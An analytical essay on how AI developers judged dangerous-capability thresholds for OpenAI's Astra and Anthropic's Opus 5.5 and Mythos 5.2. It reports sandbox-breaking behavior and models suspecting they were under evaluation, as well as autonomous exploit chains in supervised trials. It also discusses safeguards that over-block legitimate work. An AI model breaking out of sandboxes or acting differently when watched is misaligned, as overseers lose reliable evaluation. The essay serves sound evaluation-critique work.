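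OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, raised the verdict to Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This is the paper's most impressive number but also its least useful, because Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

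OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. The published benchmark results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders, and the default public version is more restricted.

The strongest evidence came from two supervised trials, in which experts watched for safety but gave Astra no ideas or directions. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. In one trial, it took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra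 started with an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

The threshold refers to "many" systems, though, and OpenAI's two trials don't cover many. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its results support the claim that Astra can attack a broad range of systems, but raise doubt about how well defended those systems were. OpenAI's trials are stronger evidence that Astra can attack well-defended systems, though they leave its breadth in doubt.

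OpenAI's verdict combines the two, which seems reasonable, though a strict reader could object that nobody has shown the model meeting the whole threshold in a single case. An expert also had to notice the missing protections in the browser, but I don't think this matters much, because an attacker whose exploit failed on the official release would have noticed too.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

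Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The card's summary does not specify which snapshot of the model the biology tests used.

To decide whether Opus 5.5 reached CB-2, Anthropic compared it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short because of certain weaknesses. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 also fell short, because the weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

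This is a sensible way to use evidence if each weakness would stop an attacker, which is a matter of judgement. An expert who could correct the model's mistakes might still get a lot of help from it. Anthropic made a related distinction in June, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but didn't reach CB-2. The two judgements are consistent only because CB-2 requires more than significant help.

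Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss small gains that add up. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes the same reasoning in the card for that model, which Anthropic released in July. The reasoning was that Opus 5 was about as capable as the Mythos models, so it hadn't reached any threshold that they hadn't. If each of five successive models were 10 percent better than the last (an invented figure), none would differ much from its predecessor, but the fifth would be 61 percent better than the model that started the chain. Evaluators should therefore compare a new model with the last one they tested thoroughly, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

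The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Two verdicts of "not reached" may therefore refer to different standards.

### The November verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. It also reports that the two models expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

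Anthropic again decided that its model, Mythos 5.2, didn't reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from an exercise where teams of experts worked on difficult scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

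The time saved nearly doubled, but the verdict stayed the same because Anthropic gave more weight to feasibility and judgement. thezvi agrees with the verdict but rightly asks what number would have changed it. The working days saved are graders' estimates, so nobody should put too much weight on the increase, but without a figure set in advance, it is hard to see how any result could have forced a different conclusion.

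The decision on AI research was closer. One of Anthropic's tests for that threshold is whether AI has sustainably doubled the pace of its own development. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The best estimate is just under a doubling and the range extends well past it, so "cannot rule out" looks like the natural verdict. Anthropic instead decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the threshold, and thezvi objects strongly.

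However, METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model, an early version of the Mythos 5.2 family that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, though thezvi considers the internal model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The estimate is therefore better evidence about what was happening inside Anthropic than about the model its customers can use.

### For and against acting on a possibility

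The main argument for precautionary verdicts is that safeguards take time to build, while an attacker can use a dangerous ability on the day of release. OpenAI's August decision gave it 25 days of tighter security before it had the evidence for a firm verdict, and the precaution proved justified. This is only one case, and a company is more likely to publicize a precaution that was right.

There is also some evidence of real users of the kind these safeguards are meant to stop. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. That doesn't show how much the models helped them.

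Precaution, however, can hinder people with legitimate work to do. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt defensive security work, and even tasks with no obvious connection to security. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection. This is a good argument for narrower safeguards, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have waited for proof before adding any.

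A more serious objection is that a developer can settle for "cannot rule out" instead of finding out what a model can do. Once it has the safeguards for a threshold, it can apply them to every new model and stop running the expensive tests. A model that barely helps a novice then gets the same rating as one that helps a great deal, and the difference matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the safeguards.

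Developers also apply the precaution unevenly. They seem more willing to assume that a model has reached a threshold when they already have practical safeguards for it. Anthropic treats its models as CB-1 but asks for stronger evidence before treating them as CB-2, even though failing to recognize a CB-2 model would be worse. OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra is an exception. Its August verdict is probably the best example for other developers, because it came with immediate restrictions and further tests that could settle the question.

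### Proposals for common thresholds

Even careful verdicts are hard to compare across companies. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much additional harm a model could cause. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, so the lack of a "Critical" rating for Opus 5.5 doesn't show that it is less capable than Astra.

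Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, with a shared way to measure it. For misuse, they would convert abilities into expected harm. For each type of attack, the harm in a year is

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. Subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI gives the harm the model adds. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public service, less for restricted access and possibly more for open weights.

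As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 percent, the total becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. Multiplying by a release factor of 0.25 for restricted access reduces the added cost to $10 million, while a factor of 3 for open weights raises it to $120 million. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold under one form of release and above it under another, a difference that a threshold based on ability alone can't account for.

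The weakness is that nobody knows most of these numbers. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and the estimate they use for the worldwide cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose any numerical minimum. For AI research, they would instead measure the rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the earlier trend.

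A dollar threshold based on guesses would still depend on judgement, but the judgement would be in the inputs, where it is harder to see. For now, the shared measurement is the more useful part of the proposal. If every developer ran some of the same tests, on a comparable version of its model and with the same rules for refusals, outsiders could at least tell whether two companies had reached different verdicts on similar evidence.

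### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

1. What exactly would the model have to do to reach the threshold, and has the developer changed the wording since its last verdict?
2. Which version did the evaluators test? Did it refuse, and was it at least as capable as the one people will be able to use?
3. Is the verdict that the ability is shown, that it is ruled out, or that it can't be ruled out?
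4. Which one or two results carry the verdict, and would it survive without them?
5. For a success, did anyone check for leaked answers, cheating and human help?
6. For a failure, how likely is it that a capable model would have failed the same test?
7. Do the tests that agree share a weakness, such as the same format, harness or grader?
8. What result would have changed the verdict, and did the developer say so before testing?
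9. Who outside the company checked the evidence, with what access and for how long?
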